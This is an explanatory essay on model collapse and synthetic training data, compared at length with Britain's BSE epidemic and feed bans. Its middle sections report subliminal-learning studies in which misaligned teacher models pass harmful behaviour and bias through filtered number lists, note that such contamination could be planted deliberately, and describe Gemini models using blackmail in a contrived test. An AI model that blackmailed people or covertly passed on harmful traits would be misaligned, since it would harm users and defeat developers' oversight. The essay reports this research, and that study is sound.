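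Microsoft went further with Phi-4, a fairly small model. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin et al., 2024) states that synthetic data made up 40 per cent of the training mixture, and web pages rewritten by a model another 15 per cent. Phi-4 did very well for its size on mathematics and reasoning. But in preliminary experiments, models trained without ordinary web text were noticeably weaker on trivia questions. Theory predicts that synthetic data will lose rare cases such as obscure facts, although a company could also lose them by not asking its model to write about them.

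Both reports are from 2024, and the developers of the leading closed models have generally published much less about their training mixtures, so outsiders have to judge mainly by results. Those results show little sign of a general decline. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict unseen text before any later training. The text was OpenAI's own code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual relationship between loss and computing power would have suggested a slowdown.

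These figures are hard to reconcile with the prediction that AI-generated text on the web would soon make new models worse than old ones. They can't show whether the models would have improved even faster on purely human data, which is the comparison Wu and colleagues use. They are also a poor measure of performance on rare cases, because loss is an average. Suppose 99 per cent of the words in a test are ordinary, with an average loss of 0.96, and 1 per cent are rare, with an average loss of 5. The overall loss is 1.00. If the loss falls to 0.86 on the ordinary words and rises to 8 on the rare ones, the overall loss still falls, to 0.93. But loss rises steeply when a model gives almost no probability to a word that then appears, so a model that had lost rare cases altogether would do badly on any test that contained enough of them.

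A company's own code is an unusually favourable test. It contains few obscure diseases or minority languages, and automatic checking works best on programming. If AI models wrote part of the code, it may also have become easier for models to predict, for the reason that Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues identified. A low loss shows that a model predicts other people's text well, not that its own answers are varied. Later training can narrow those answers without affecting the pretraining figures. To measure variety, someone would have to ask successive models the same open-ended questions many times and count the different answers. They would also have to test rare cases separately.

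## Can models pass on faults that ordinary tests miss?

In experiments, a model can pick up an unwanted trait from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to the trait and the new model's overall test scores stay the same. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an example in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They told one language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained on those lists, began naming the owl as its favourite animal.

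### Owls in the numbers

The experiment starts with two copies of the same model. Researchers instruct one copy, the teacher, to love owls, then give it a few numbers at a time and ask it to continue the list. They discard any reply that contains something other than numbers. Then they fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining replies and ask it about animals without mentioning owls. A control student gets the same training on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal.

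According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and trained on numbers written by a teacher model named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for the controls. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. When the teacher was "misaligned", meaning it tended to give harmful answers, its student did too, although the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

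In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on number lists generated by a misaligned teacher model. After training, nearly 30 per cent of the student model's valid answers were harmful.

The rate can be much higher when the teacher writes ordinary text. For *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to give bad medical or sports answers, then had these teachers answer harmless questions on many topics. Another AI model removed every response that looked harmful. Students trained on the remaining responses gave harmful answers 57.6 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent for the original model and 83.3 per cent for the teachers.

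Filtering fails in these experiments because a filter removes only what it can recognise, and number lists contain very little to recognise. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that a simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving model's number lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary text can carry more faint traces of a trait, so some of the transfer in Askin and colleagues' experiment may have come from clues that a better filter would catch.

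A teacher model can pass on a fault without writing the training text. In another experiment, the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only rated how likely each word was. The students' rate of harmful answers rose to 67.2 per cent. A developer who checked only the text, or only recorded who wrote it, would miss the source of the problem.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning mainly happens when teacher and student start as the same model. A toy model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, shows why. Its number lists depend on a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Both a and b start at zero. Raising the teacher's a to 1 gives it a preference for owls and also raises its a + b to 1. The student trains only on the teacher's number lists, so training raises its own a + b to 1. Because a and b contribute equally to the error, each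 rises to 0.5, which gives the student half the teacher's preference for owls. A different student model might use b + c for number lists and a for owls, and the same training would leave its a at zero.

The general argument is similar. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting point by a small change δ in its parameters, and the matrix J gives the effect of small parameter changes on the outputs used for training. If training reduces the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJδ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

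δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²,

which is never negative. On any training data, then, the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. The argument covers only small steps, and it does not guarantee that the student will acquire any particular trait.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for this movement inside real models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that instructing a model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and that training a student on the teacher's numbers produces a similar shift in the student. Undoing the shift removed more than half of the trait. For four animals, including raccoons and giraffes, adding the shift directly to a model did not change its favourite animal, and students did not learn those preferences either.

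A shared starting point makes the effect much stronger, but it isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of trials with small open models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting values and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19 per cent of students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A few increases were far larger, up to 61 points, but many of the strongest results between different models came after unusually long training, which also damaged the students' general command of language.

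### How far the effect extends

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal experiment with Qwen, then repeated it with actors and politicians. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78 per cent after training on numbers from a model that favoured Trump. It also became less likely to decline questions about politicians, a change nobody had trained it to make. But training on numbers from a model that favoured elephants made Qwen less likely to name elephants, and another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect for any trait.

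Models can pass on skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters in words after training on a more skilled teacher's answers to general instructions. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), training on numbers alone also changed how models represented images. Of 56 students, 53 came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait, and the shift was about as large when the teacher hated the thing concerned. A test of the students' favourites alone could miss this shift.

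Whether a student model picks up a trait from its teacher depends heavily on how it is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time when they adjusted all its parameters, and 87 per cent of the time when they froze the model and trained only a very small add-on, called an adapter. Developers often use adapters because they are cheap. The researchers suggest that a tightly limited update favours simple changes, and a general fondness for cats is simpler than thousands of small adjustments to number lists. They also found that more varied examples strengthened the effect, so adjusting all the parameters can pass on a trait too if the dataset is large enough.

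### Bias that grows

The same process that can pass on a fondness for cats could also pass on a prejudice. Someone could also contaminate training data on purpose, and *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) suggests that the usual tests might reveal little. After training on harmless-looking text from a biased model, three open models scored 22 to 35 points higher on a measure of bias against Muslims. Their bias scores for other religious groups changed by five points or less, and their accuracy in science, mathematics and programming by 0.12 percentage points or less.

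Those results cover a single round of training. Xie and Hu point out that most work on subliminal learning stops there, so it is unclear whether traits last over several rounds. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tested more than one round of training on preference labels, where one model picks the better of two answers and developers train another model on its choices. It found that the judging model's favourite animal could influence the trained model through these choices, in some cases more strongly after the second round than after the first.

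Bias can also grow without any hidden signal, because the usual settings for generating text make common choices even more common. Suppose 30 per cent of the heart attack patients in a set of medical records are women, and a model trained on those records writes new ones. A common setting, a temperature of 0.8, raises the odds of each choice to the power of 1.25. The odds of a patient being male rise from 2.3 to 1 to 2.9 to 1, so women make up 26 per cent of the patients in the new records. If each later model trains only on the previous model's records, women's share falls to 7 per cent by the fifth generation. If half of each generation's training data is the original records, women's share levels off at about 20 per cent.

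A diagnostic model trained on the later records would have fewer examples of heart attacks in women and would probably be worse at recognising them. If its developers took the test cases from the same records, its overall score might even rise. Counting the women in those records would reveal the problem in minutes, but someone would have to think of doing it.

### Rare diseases

Losing rare cases is dangerous in medicine for a similar reason. If a disease affects one in every 1,000 patients in a clinic, and a model goes from recognising it 80 per cent of the time to never recognising it, the model's overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points. A test on 2,000 ordinary patients would include about two with the disease, and roughly one such test in seven would include none.

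A separate test on 50 confirmed cases would reveal the fault, because the old model would catch about 40 of them and the new one would catch none. But a hospital would have to search the records of about 50,000 patients to find that many cases, and many more for a rarer disease. Without that test, the fault could go unnoticed for years, because doctors miss rare diseases anyway and each error would look like an isolated one.

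These figures are hypothetical, but the mechanism is the one that Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated, in which rare cases disappear first.

### Goblins and Gemini

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case from a commercial product, a trivial fault in which the company's models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. In November 2025, OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1. While training the model for an optional "Nerdy" personality, the company had unknowingly given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins.

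The habit of mentioning goblins then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks that reusing model-written answers as training data helped reinforce it, and later found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The company retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. No test score fell, but users and employees noticed the goblins because they were odd. A similar increase in how often a model recommended one brand of painkiller would have been much harder to spot.

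Synthetic data was only part of the cause in that case, since the scoring error came first. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports a more direct link in Gemini. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers.) It looks at three traits: responding with negative emotion when a user keeps saying the model is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and using blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The negative emotion depended little on which model had written the training answers. The confusion about dates and the blackmail persisted when the team trained Gemini 3 Flash on answers from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when other companies' models had answered the same 10,000 prompts.

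The team then tried two ways to remove the date confusion and the blackmail. Deleting the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect on the date confusion, but it disappeared when the team kept those prompts and replaced Gemini's answers with another model's. Both methods had similar effects on the blackmail when the team applied them to 540 prompts that involved role-play.

The researchers count these results as evidence against subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models had different starting points. Tang and colleagues' results weaken that argument a little, but mild traces of each trait in the remaining answers are a more likely explanation than subliminal learning. Whatever the cause, deleting the obvious examples did not work, and that matters more to someone using the model. The problem may also affect more than these two traits. Google DeepMind's *SFT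 drives Gemini's safety properties* traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, not to later stages, though the team does not claim this for other companies' models.

| Hazard | Who could be harmed | How long it could go unnoticed | Test that could reveal it | Seen outside experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference or harmful behaviour | People who rely on the model's advice | Weeks if the harm is frequent, indefinitely if it is narrow | Comparing everyday answers with those of a model trained on other data | Google DeepMind traced traits between Gemini models, probably without a subliminal signal |
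| Bias against a group | Members of that group | Years, if average scores hold up | Changing only the group named in a question | Biased models are common, but human data is biased too, so the source is hard to prove |
| Loss of rare cases | Patients with unusual diseases, for example | Years, because each error looks isolated | A separate test with enough confirmed rare cases | Microsoft saw weaker trivia scores in preliminary trials without ordinary web text |
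| Loss of variety | People with less common needs, views or ways of writing | Years, because each answer looks fine alone | Asking one open question many times and counting the different answers | Hard to establish, because later training also narrows a model's answers |
| Odd habits | Usually nobody | About four months at OpenAI from the first count to the retirement of the personality | Comparing word counts between releases | Yes, in ChatGPT |

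The times are rough judgements, apart from OpenAI's.

### Would ordinary testing and varied data be enough?

A sceptic could say that most of this happens only in laboratories. Researchers plant a simple, strong trait in a teacher model, train a copy of the same model on only that teacher's output, and then ask the copy about the trait. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favourite animals are simplistic traits, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that naturally arising traits may transfer differently. Commercial training data comes from many sources, which should dilute any one model's quirks.

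The evidence on dilution is mixed. When Google DeepMind's team replaced a random share of Gemini's answers with another model's, the confusion about dates fell roughly in proportion. But using Gemini's answers for only 89 of the 10,000 prompts was enough to increase blackmail.

Varying the topics does not help if the same faulty teacher model writes all the answers. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, student models picked up much more harmful behaviour from 1,200 questions on many topics than from 7,500 mathematics problems, where the harmful rate was 25.6 per cent. The teacher's answers have to be diluted with data from other sources, such as people or unrelated models. A company that scrapes the whole web gets some of this data automatically, but one that fine-tunes its latest model on that model's own output does not.

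The sceptic has a stronger case about severe faults. A model that gives harmful advice in more than half of its answers would fail any reasonable safety test, and its developer could probably repair it. Askin and colleagues reduced harmful behaviour to near its original level by retraining their student models with a well-behaved teacher. Liu and colleagues prevented most of it during training by penalising movement in the direction associated with the trait. This reduced harmful answers from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. But their method works only for a trait that someone has already identified.

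Ordinary testing has the same weakness, because testers mostly look for faults they have thought of. Even the right question can fail if it is too direct. When asked for their favourite animal in one word, many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen", the name of the model, but they mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a short story. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that testing only for the teacher's own trait can miss related changes in other traits. Developers would be more likely to find an unknown trait if they gave the old and new models thousands of everyday requests and looked for consistent differences in the answers. This comparison would have caught the goblins early, though it would still miss a fault that both models shared.

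## Where does the comparison with BSE hold, and where does it fail?

A model with a hidden fault resembles an infected cow that still looks healthy. The comparison with BSE helps explain how such a fault can spread, but it is a poor guide to how much harm will follow. Developers can test a model in days, return to older data if the model is bad, and often improve a model by using synthetic data. British officials had no similar advantages with BSE.

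| Point | BSE | Synthetic training data | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output becomes input | Cattle ate the remains of other cattle | Models train on the output of other models | Yes |
| Mixed supply | Renderers mixed infected and healthy carcasses | Web pages by people and by AI sit side by side | Yes, but mixing spread BSE and usually protects models |
| Late harm | About five years | Days for most faults, perhaps years for narrow ones | Partly |
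| No reliable test of the raw material | No test for live cattle before symptoms | Detectors of AI text make many mistakes | Mostly |
| One body promotes and regulates | MAFF | The EU's AI Office | Yes, on paper |
| Second chances | Nobody could recall meat that people had eaten | Developers can retrain on old data | No |
| Benefits | Infection added nothing to the feed | Synthetic data often improves models | No |
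| First loser | Farmers and beef eaters, not renderers | Usually the developer | Mostly not |
| Known deaths | 178 in the UK | None | No |

### Recycling and mixing

The equations in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) treat AI models and collections of text as two populations that infect each other. Filtering the text or retraining the model cures the infection, but either can be infected again. Wang based three scenarios on public estimates of how common AI text is. In all three, each infection led to more than one other, so contamination spread.

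Those equations treat every model as either infected or healthy, which fits cattle better than AI models. Training on some AI text may make a model much worse, slightly worse or better. Wang also ran more than a thousand training experiments, in which the share of synthetic data mattered most. Drawing the synthetic text from several models instead of one helped a little when all the training data was synthetic, and made no difference when half of it was.

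Mixing also has opposite effects in the two cases. It spread BSE to more cattle, but when developers mix human text with AI output, the human text usually limits the damage, as keeping a tenth of the original articles did in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues. Dilution does not prevent every fault, though. Google DeepMind's team found that Gemini's answers to only 89 of 10,000 prompts could increase blackmail in a later model, which is closer to how BSE spread.

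### A supply that nobody can sort

About 24 per cent of the web pages that crawlers could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which studied 5.1 million pages collected since 2019. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, up from less than five a year in the previous two years.

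Their detectors' error rates varied with the language and the kind of site. One detector caught only 15 per cent of the AI text in a set of non-English test passages. The researchers corrected for such errors partly by running the detectors on pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text to find, so nearly every detection was false. This correction gives a good estimate of how many pages contain AI text, but it doesn't show which ones do. Estimates of how many infected cattle people ate have the same limitation.

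However, an imperfect test is more useful for training data than it would have been for beef. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of AI pages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If 240 of 1,000 pages contain AI text, the detector catches 192 of them and also flags 38 of the 760 human pages. Discarding every flagged page leaves 770, of which 48, or about 6 per cent, contain AI text. On most of the experimental evidence, a model could train on that mixture with little harm. With beef, each infected cow that the test missed would still have exposed the people who ate it to BSE, however many others the test caught.

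Developers can also choose which sites to collect data from. On the sites with the most links from other important sites, such as the Internet Archive and Wikimedia, Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6 per cent of pages. On the least connected sites, mostly those of small businesses and local organisations, the figure was 27.5 per cent. Farmers had no comparable way to choose between batches of feed. But a developer who avoided the less connected sites would also miss much of the web's variety, including the rare cases that models tend to lose.

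### One body, two jobs

Like MAFF, the European Union's AI Office has to both promote an industry and regulate it. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* makes the office responsible for implementing and enforcing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and requires it to "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" that contribute to Europe's competitiveness and growth. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists an "AI Safety" unit alongside an "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination" unit. The office can evaluate general-purpose models and punish companies that break the rules, and it promotes a strategy to get more European businesses to use AI.

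The similarity is real, but it shows only that the office could face the same conflict. Nothing in either document suggests that it has put sales before safety, and both duties are public. The office also has a scientific panel of independent experts who can alert it to unforeseen risks, whereas in 1987 nobody outside MAFF was assessing the risk from BSE. The panel guards against that failure if its members see the evidence in time and the office responds to them.

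### What a developer can do that a farmer could not

A farmer who bought infected feed in 1983 might not have seen a sick cow until 1988, whereas a developer can put thousands of questions to a new model in a few days, before any customer uses it. Common or strange faults, such as the goblins, can come to light fairly quickly even if they get past the first tests. Long delays are likely only with narrow faults.

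If a model turns out badly, its developer can go back to an earlier version or train again on older data, whereas brain damage from BSE cannot be repaired. Schaeffer and colleagues say in *Position* that the leading companies already hold large collections of human data. But retraining costs money, and the company cannot recall text from the faulty model that is already on the web, or copies of the model that other people have downloaded.

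A ban on synthetic data would also sacrifice more than the feed ban did. Meat and bone meal supplied useful protein, but the infection it carried had no benefit. British farmers have had to raise cattle without ruminant protein since 1988. The benefit and hazard of synthetic data are harder to separate, because a student model picks up its teacher's skills and faults in the same way. Developers who gave up synthetic data would lose improvements such as the faster training that Kang and colleagues measured.

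Nobody has traced a death to model collapse. The absence of known deaths is reasonable evidence against the most dramatic predictions, because it would be easy to notice if a widely used medical model started producing gibberish. It is weak evidence against narrow faults, because the patients they harmed would look like any others with a missed diagnosis. A regulator who took it as proof of safety would repeat Gummer's mistake about beef.

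### Who pays for contaminated data?

When a new model is bad, the developer usually suffers first, because it has paid for the training and customers can go elsewhere. This gives developers a reason to be careful that renderers lacked, since the harm from infected meal fell on farmers who lost cattle and on people who ate the beef. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues accept that developers have this incentive, but argue that much of the harm falls on developers' future competitors.

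The argument starts from the difficulty of removing AI text once it is on the web. Detection is weak, and anyone can change the date on a page, so the only collections that are almost certainly clean are those made before generative AI became widely available in 2022. Established companies hold many of these, and some also have private stores of e-mails, messages and photographs that no newcomer can get. Companies with more popular AI products also add more to the contamination, so those that contaminate the web most may be the ones that least need clean data from it.

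Burden and colleagues compare clean data to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945, which manufacturers of sensitive instruments needed because later steel was slightly radioactive. But old steel works as well as it ever did, while text from before 2022 contains nothing about later events. Every company needs some new data, so even the established ones cannot entirely avoid the contamination problem.

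How much newcomers lose depends on how harmful the contamination is. If models can train on mixed data with little damage, as the accumulation experiments suggest, a clean collection is only a modest advantage. Newcomers can also use old snapshots from Common Crawl, an archive that regularly copies much of the public web. Newcomers lose more if Dohmatob and colleagues are right that a small share of faulty data eventually stops a model from improving, because the owners of clean data could then keep improving their models after everyone else had stopped. Either way, the harm is mainly to competition, which is a better reason to give newcomers access to data than to limit synthetic data on safety grounds.

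Users can be harmed too. Burden and colleagues note that the decline from one model to the next "may not even be noticed", which weakens the case for relying on developers' self-interest. A company has a strong incentive to fix a fault that drives customers away, but much less to look for one that harms a few patients who never learn the cause.

### A warning about analogies

The Southwood Working Party relied on an analogy with scrapie to conclude that BSE was unlikely to infect people, which nobody had tested. A regulator who restricted synthetic data because BSE was a disaster would make the same error, but could overestimate the risk instead of underestimating it.

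The working party may even have been right about the origin of BSE. Adam's *BSE origins remain obscure, but the epidemic is clearer* describes a July 2001 review by Gabriel Horn, which concluded that ordinary scrapie could still have been the source. The Phillips Inquiry had called this implausible months earlier. If Horn was right, BSE could have come from scrapie and still have infected people, although scrapie itself is not known to do so. Similarly, training on AI output is a form of recycling, but that does not show that its results will resemble those of recycling carcasses.

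Analogies were useful in the BSE years when people treated them as a reason to investigate further. The advisers who met in May 1988 also started from scrapie and CJD, but they concluded that BSE might be transmissible to humans, a possibility the working party used the same comparison to dismiss. Researchers can test many claims about synthetic data in days or weeks, much faster than anyone could have tested the link with scrapie, so a regulator has less excuse for relying on an analogy.

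An analogy can also lead people to settle on a remedy before they look at the evidence. The Star's *Inbred, gibberish or just Mad?* reports that the academic Jathan Sadowski called the problem "Habsburg AI", after the inbred royal family. That comparison suggests adding fresh human data. Burden and colleagues compare collapse to photocopying a photocopy, which suggests keeping the original data, while the comparison with mad cow disease suggests a ban on training on model output. The experiments support the first two remedies much better than the third.

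Drawing this lesson from BSE is itself an argument by analogy, but the lesson concerns how officials and scientists reason when they know little, so it does not depend on any similarity between models and cattle.

### Do the public claims match the experiments?

Richard Baraniuk of the Rice group told Cernea Clark that without enough fresh real data, future models are "doomed to MADness". That condition matters because in Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues' *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024), the conference version of the group's paper, models that received enough new real pictures did not get worse. ScienceAlert included the condition in its headline, *Cannibal AIs Could Risk Digital Mad Cow Disease Without Fresh Data*. Wu and colleagues have since shown that in theory a model can avoid collapse while training only on another model's output, if the other model learns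 from stable sources.

Even without fresh data, "doomed" may be too strong. According to *Position*, when the Rice group kept the same real pictures in every generation, one image generator's error score doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The Rice group counted that as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same graph showed that keeping the real pictures had prevented collapse.

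Baraniuk also told Cernea Clark that models can become "irreparably corrupted" after a few generations, and Shumailov and colleagues wrote in their abstract that "indiscriminate use" of model output causes "irreversible defects". These phrases, like Xie and Hu's "nearly impossible", are true only of models that have nothing but their own output to learn from, so they are misleading when applied to a company that keeps its data.

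*Scientific American* wrote in 2023 that AI-generated text, "even in small quantities, eventually becomes poisonous" to a model. Dohmatob and colleagues' work gives this some support, but it describes models that stop improving, which is not the same as being poisoned, and Microsoft's Phi-4 did well after training on far more than a small quantity of such text. The headline of Caswell (2026), *The internet is full of AI slop*, still referred to "poisoning the next ChatGPT", although the article covered research suggesting that tiny amounts of human data might prevent the problem.

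*AI staje się coraz głupsza?* ("Is AI getting stupider?"), a June 2026 article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, reported that a progressive loss of quality and variety was already visible in AI output. A general decline in quality is hard to reconcile with METR's figures for OpenAI's models. Variety could have declined, but AI text in the training data need not be the cause.

Some of the dismissive claims go too far as well. *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, a 2024 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called model collapse "not a near-term risk, and perhaps not any risk at all". The near-term claim has held up well for general ability, but the broader one was wrong when it appeared, because Shumailov and colleagues had already shown that models can lose rare cases. The article's own example of success, Meta's Llama 3.1, depended on checking the synthetic data, at least for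 programming. Keeping old data doesn't always prevent collapse either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it does under certain assumptions, then constructs cases outside them in which models collapse arbitrarily fast, though those cases are artificial and real models are unlikely to behave that way.

Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how many generations a simple model that learns by counting would take to be left with only one outcome. The number grows with the size and variety of the dataset. With a quadrillion words of text, they say, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. This is reassuring about overall collapse, but rare items can vanish much sooner. In the same model, an item that appears only once in the data has a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in the first generation, however large the dataset is, compared with less than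 1 per cent for an item that appears five times. Schaeffer and colleagues expect real models to lose some rare cases, and say that nobody yet knows how many or how fast.

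## Why were the BSE bans evaded, and could limits on AI-generated data be enforced?

The ban on feeding ruminant protein to cattle was the right way to address the cause of BSE. Yet more than 40,000 cattle born after it came into force on 18 July 1988 developed the disease, and many others must have caught it and been slaughtered before they showed symptoms. Some people broke the rules, but the rules also left a legal route for infected meal to reach cattle. For similar reasons, a limit on AI text in training data would be hard to enforce on the open web, though much easier to enforce inside a developer's own systems.

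### Five weeks to clear the stocks

MAFF issued the order in mid-June 1988 and gave the trade about five weeks to use up the feed it had already made. The Phillips Inquiry found that some feed merchants and farmers kept clearing their stocks after the deadline, and that thousands more cattle caught BSE as a result. To obey the ban, farmers had to throw away feed they had paid for, and they were unlikely to get caught if they ignored it because their cattle would look healthy for years.

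Leftover feed can explain only some of the later cases, because it keeps for only months. Infected cattle born in 1990 or later had generally caught the disease another way.

### Pig feed and cattle feed from the same mill

The ban did not cover feed for pigs and poultry. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, MAFF officials had considered banning ruminant protein from all animal feed but rejected the idea because pigs and poultry ate most of this protein, and renderers would have lost their main market. Nobody knew whether these animals could catch BSE. In June 1988 Keith Meldrum, the new Chief Veterinary Officer, admitted to a colleague that ruminant protein in pig feed might contain the BSE agent and that it was "unknown" whether the agent would infect a pig.

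Pigs turned out not to catch BSE from feed, but leaving them out of the ban did great harm to cattle because many mills made feed for several species on the same machinery. In a hypothetical example, a mill mixes ten tonnes of pig feed containing 5 per cent meat and bone meal, and 50 kilograms of it stays in the mixer and conveyors. The next ten tonnes, for dairy cows, will contain 2.5 kilograms of meal. A cow eating eight kilograms of that feed a day would swallow about two grams of meal, even though no one had deliberately broken the ban.

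The officials who considered this assumed that such small amounts were harmless. The inquiry found that they had no evidence for the assumption and had not asked their scientific advisers. The Central Veterinary Laboratory later fed calves measured amounts of brain from cattle with BSE, and one gram was enough to infect them. In a follow-up experiment, a thousandth of a gram infected one calf out of 15. A cow's brain weighs more than 400 grams, so a single brain could contain hundreds of infectious doses before rendering destroyed some of the agent.

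Van Zwanenberg and Millstone say that contamination between feeds continued for about six years and greatly prolonged the epidemic. The government solved the problem in 1996 by banning mammalian meat and bone meal from the feed of all farm animals. Only a couple of hundred cases have been in cattle born after that ban. This rule was more drastic than the 1988 one but easier to enforce, because an inspector who found the meal in a mill no longer had to work out which animals it was for.

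### An offal ban that inspectors couldn't enforce

In September 1990, after scientists gave a pig BSE by injecting it with infected brain, the government banned specified bovine offal from all animal feed. The ban should have made contamination in the mills much less dangerous, since the meal would no longer contain the most infectious tissues. But the inquiry concluded that the ban was unenforceable as drafted. Once a brain or spinal cord was in a skip with other waste, an inspector could not tell how much of the banned material had been sent where it was supposed to go.

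In June 1995 Peter Carrigan, a consultant to the meat industry, wrote to Meldrum that people had cheated and would continue to, because the legislation had gaps "large enough to accommodate a horse and cart". Farmers Weekly's *MAFF failed to police abattoirs* reports that Carrigan recommended making meat inspectors responsible for staining the banned material, so that anyone could recognise it. Meldrum replied that this was "not practical in law".

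A national Meat Hygiene Service had taken over inspection from local councils, and the government had tightened the rules, by the time of the 1995 visits that found 48 per cent of slaughterhouses in breach. Vets found problems on 44 of 365 slaughterhouse visits (12 per cent) in November 1995 and on 17 of 272 (6 per cent) in December, according to Hansard (1996). A later answer in Hansard (1996) gives 4 per cent for the first four months of 1996.

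These figures probably exaggerate the improvement, because the 48 per cent counts abattoirs and the later figures count visits. Many of the failings were minor, such as poor record keeping, but some were serious. The government told the Lords, as recorded in Hansard, that inspectors in 1995 found 17 cases of spinal cord left in carcasses after dressing, although workers removed it before the meat left the premises. In early 1996 there were four cases in almost 1,200 visits. Frequent unannounced visits seem to have improved compliance within months, which the offal rules alone had failed to do in five years.

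### The export route

The domestic ban also sent more of the meal abroad. Britain exported 12,299 tonnes of meat meal and similar products in 1987 and 13,228 tonnes in 1988, according to Hansard (1990), before sales to the European Community roughly doubled in 1989. Meldrum told colleagues that year that the government did "not consider it morally indefensible" to export the meal, according to an account from IATP, an American farm policy institute. He reasoned that British farmers were still feeding it to pigs and poultry, as Phillips later told the French senators. This was consistent with practice in Britain, but it gave importing countries the same contamination problem.

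From 1988 to 1996, Britain exported about 67,240 tonnes of meat and bone meal to EU countries and another 145,920 tonnes elsewhere. Farmers Weekly's *Poor MBM data hamper BSE survey* notes that nobody can say how much of it came from cattle. The Netherlands banned imports early and Portugal much later, and the European Commission did not ban feeding meat and bone meal to ruminants throughout the EU until 1994. Until then, farmers in some EU countries could legally feed their cattle meal that was banned from cattle feed in Britain.

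### Why nobody saw the failure until 1994

A calf infected in the autumn of 1988 would typically have become ill in about 1993. The first cases in cattle born after the ban appeared in 1991, but they were few, and leftover feed was a reasonable explanation. That explanation became less plausible as cattle born later fell ill. The location of the cases was also a clue, because a disproportionate number were in eastern England, where local mills made a lot of feed for the region's many pigs and poultry.

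By 1994 MAFF understood that contamination in feed mills was a major cause of infections after the ban. It could have investigated the mills sooner. For most of this period inspectors had no reliable test for traces of ruminant protein in finished feed, but they could have seen without one whether a mill used the same mixer for pig and cattle feed. Total cases mostly reflected infections from before the ban, so they were no help in detecting the contamination. The total fell after peaking in 1992, which made the policy look more successful than it was.

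### How much of the web is AI text?

The web is the equivalent of the shared mill for synthetic data. Estimates of how much of its text is AI-generated range from a tenth to a half, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

Visokay and colleagues estimate about 24 per cent for August 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent. The interval is narrow because the sample was huge, and it is reliable only if they corrected properly for the detectors' mistakes. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reports a much lower figure from the Pew Research Center. In a random sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, one in ten showed signs of being written or substantially edited by AI.

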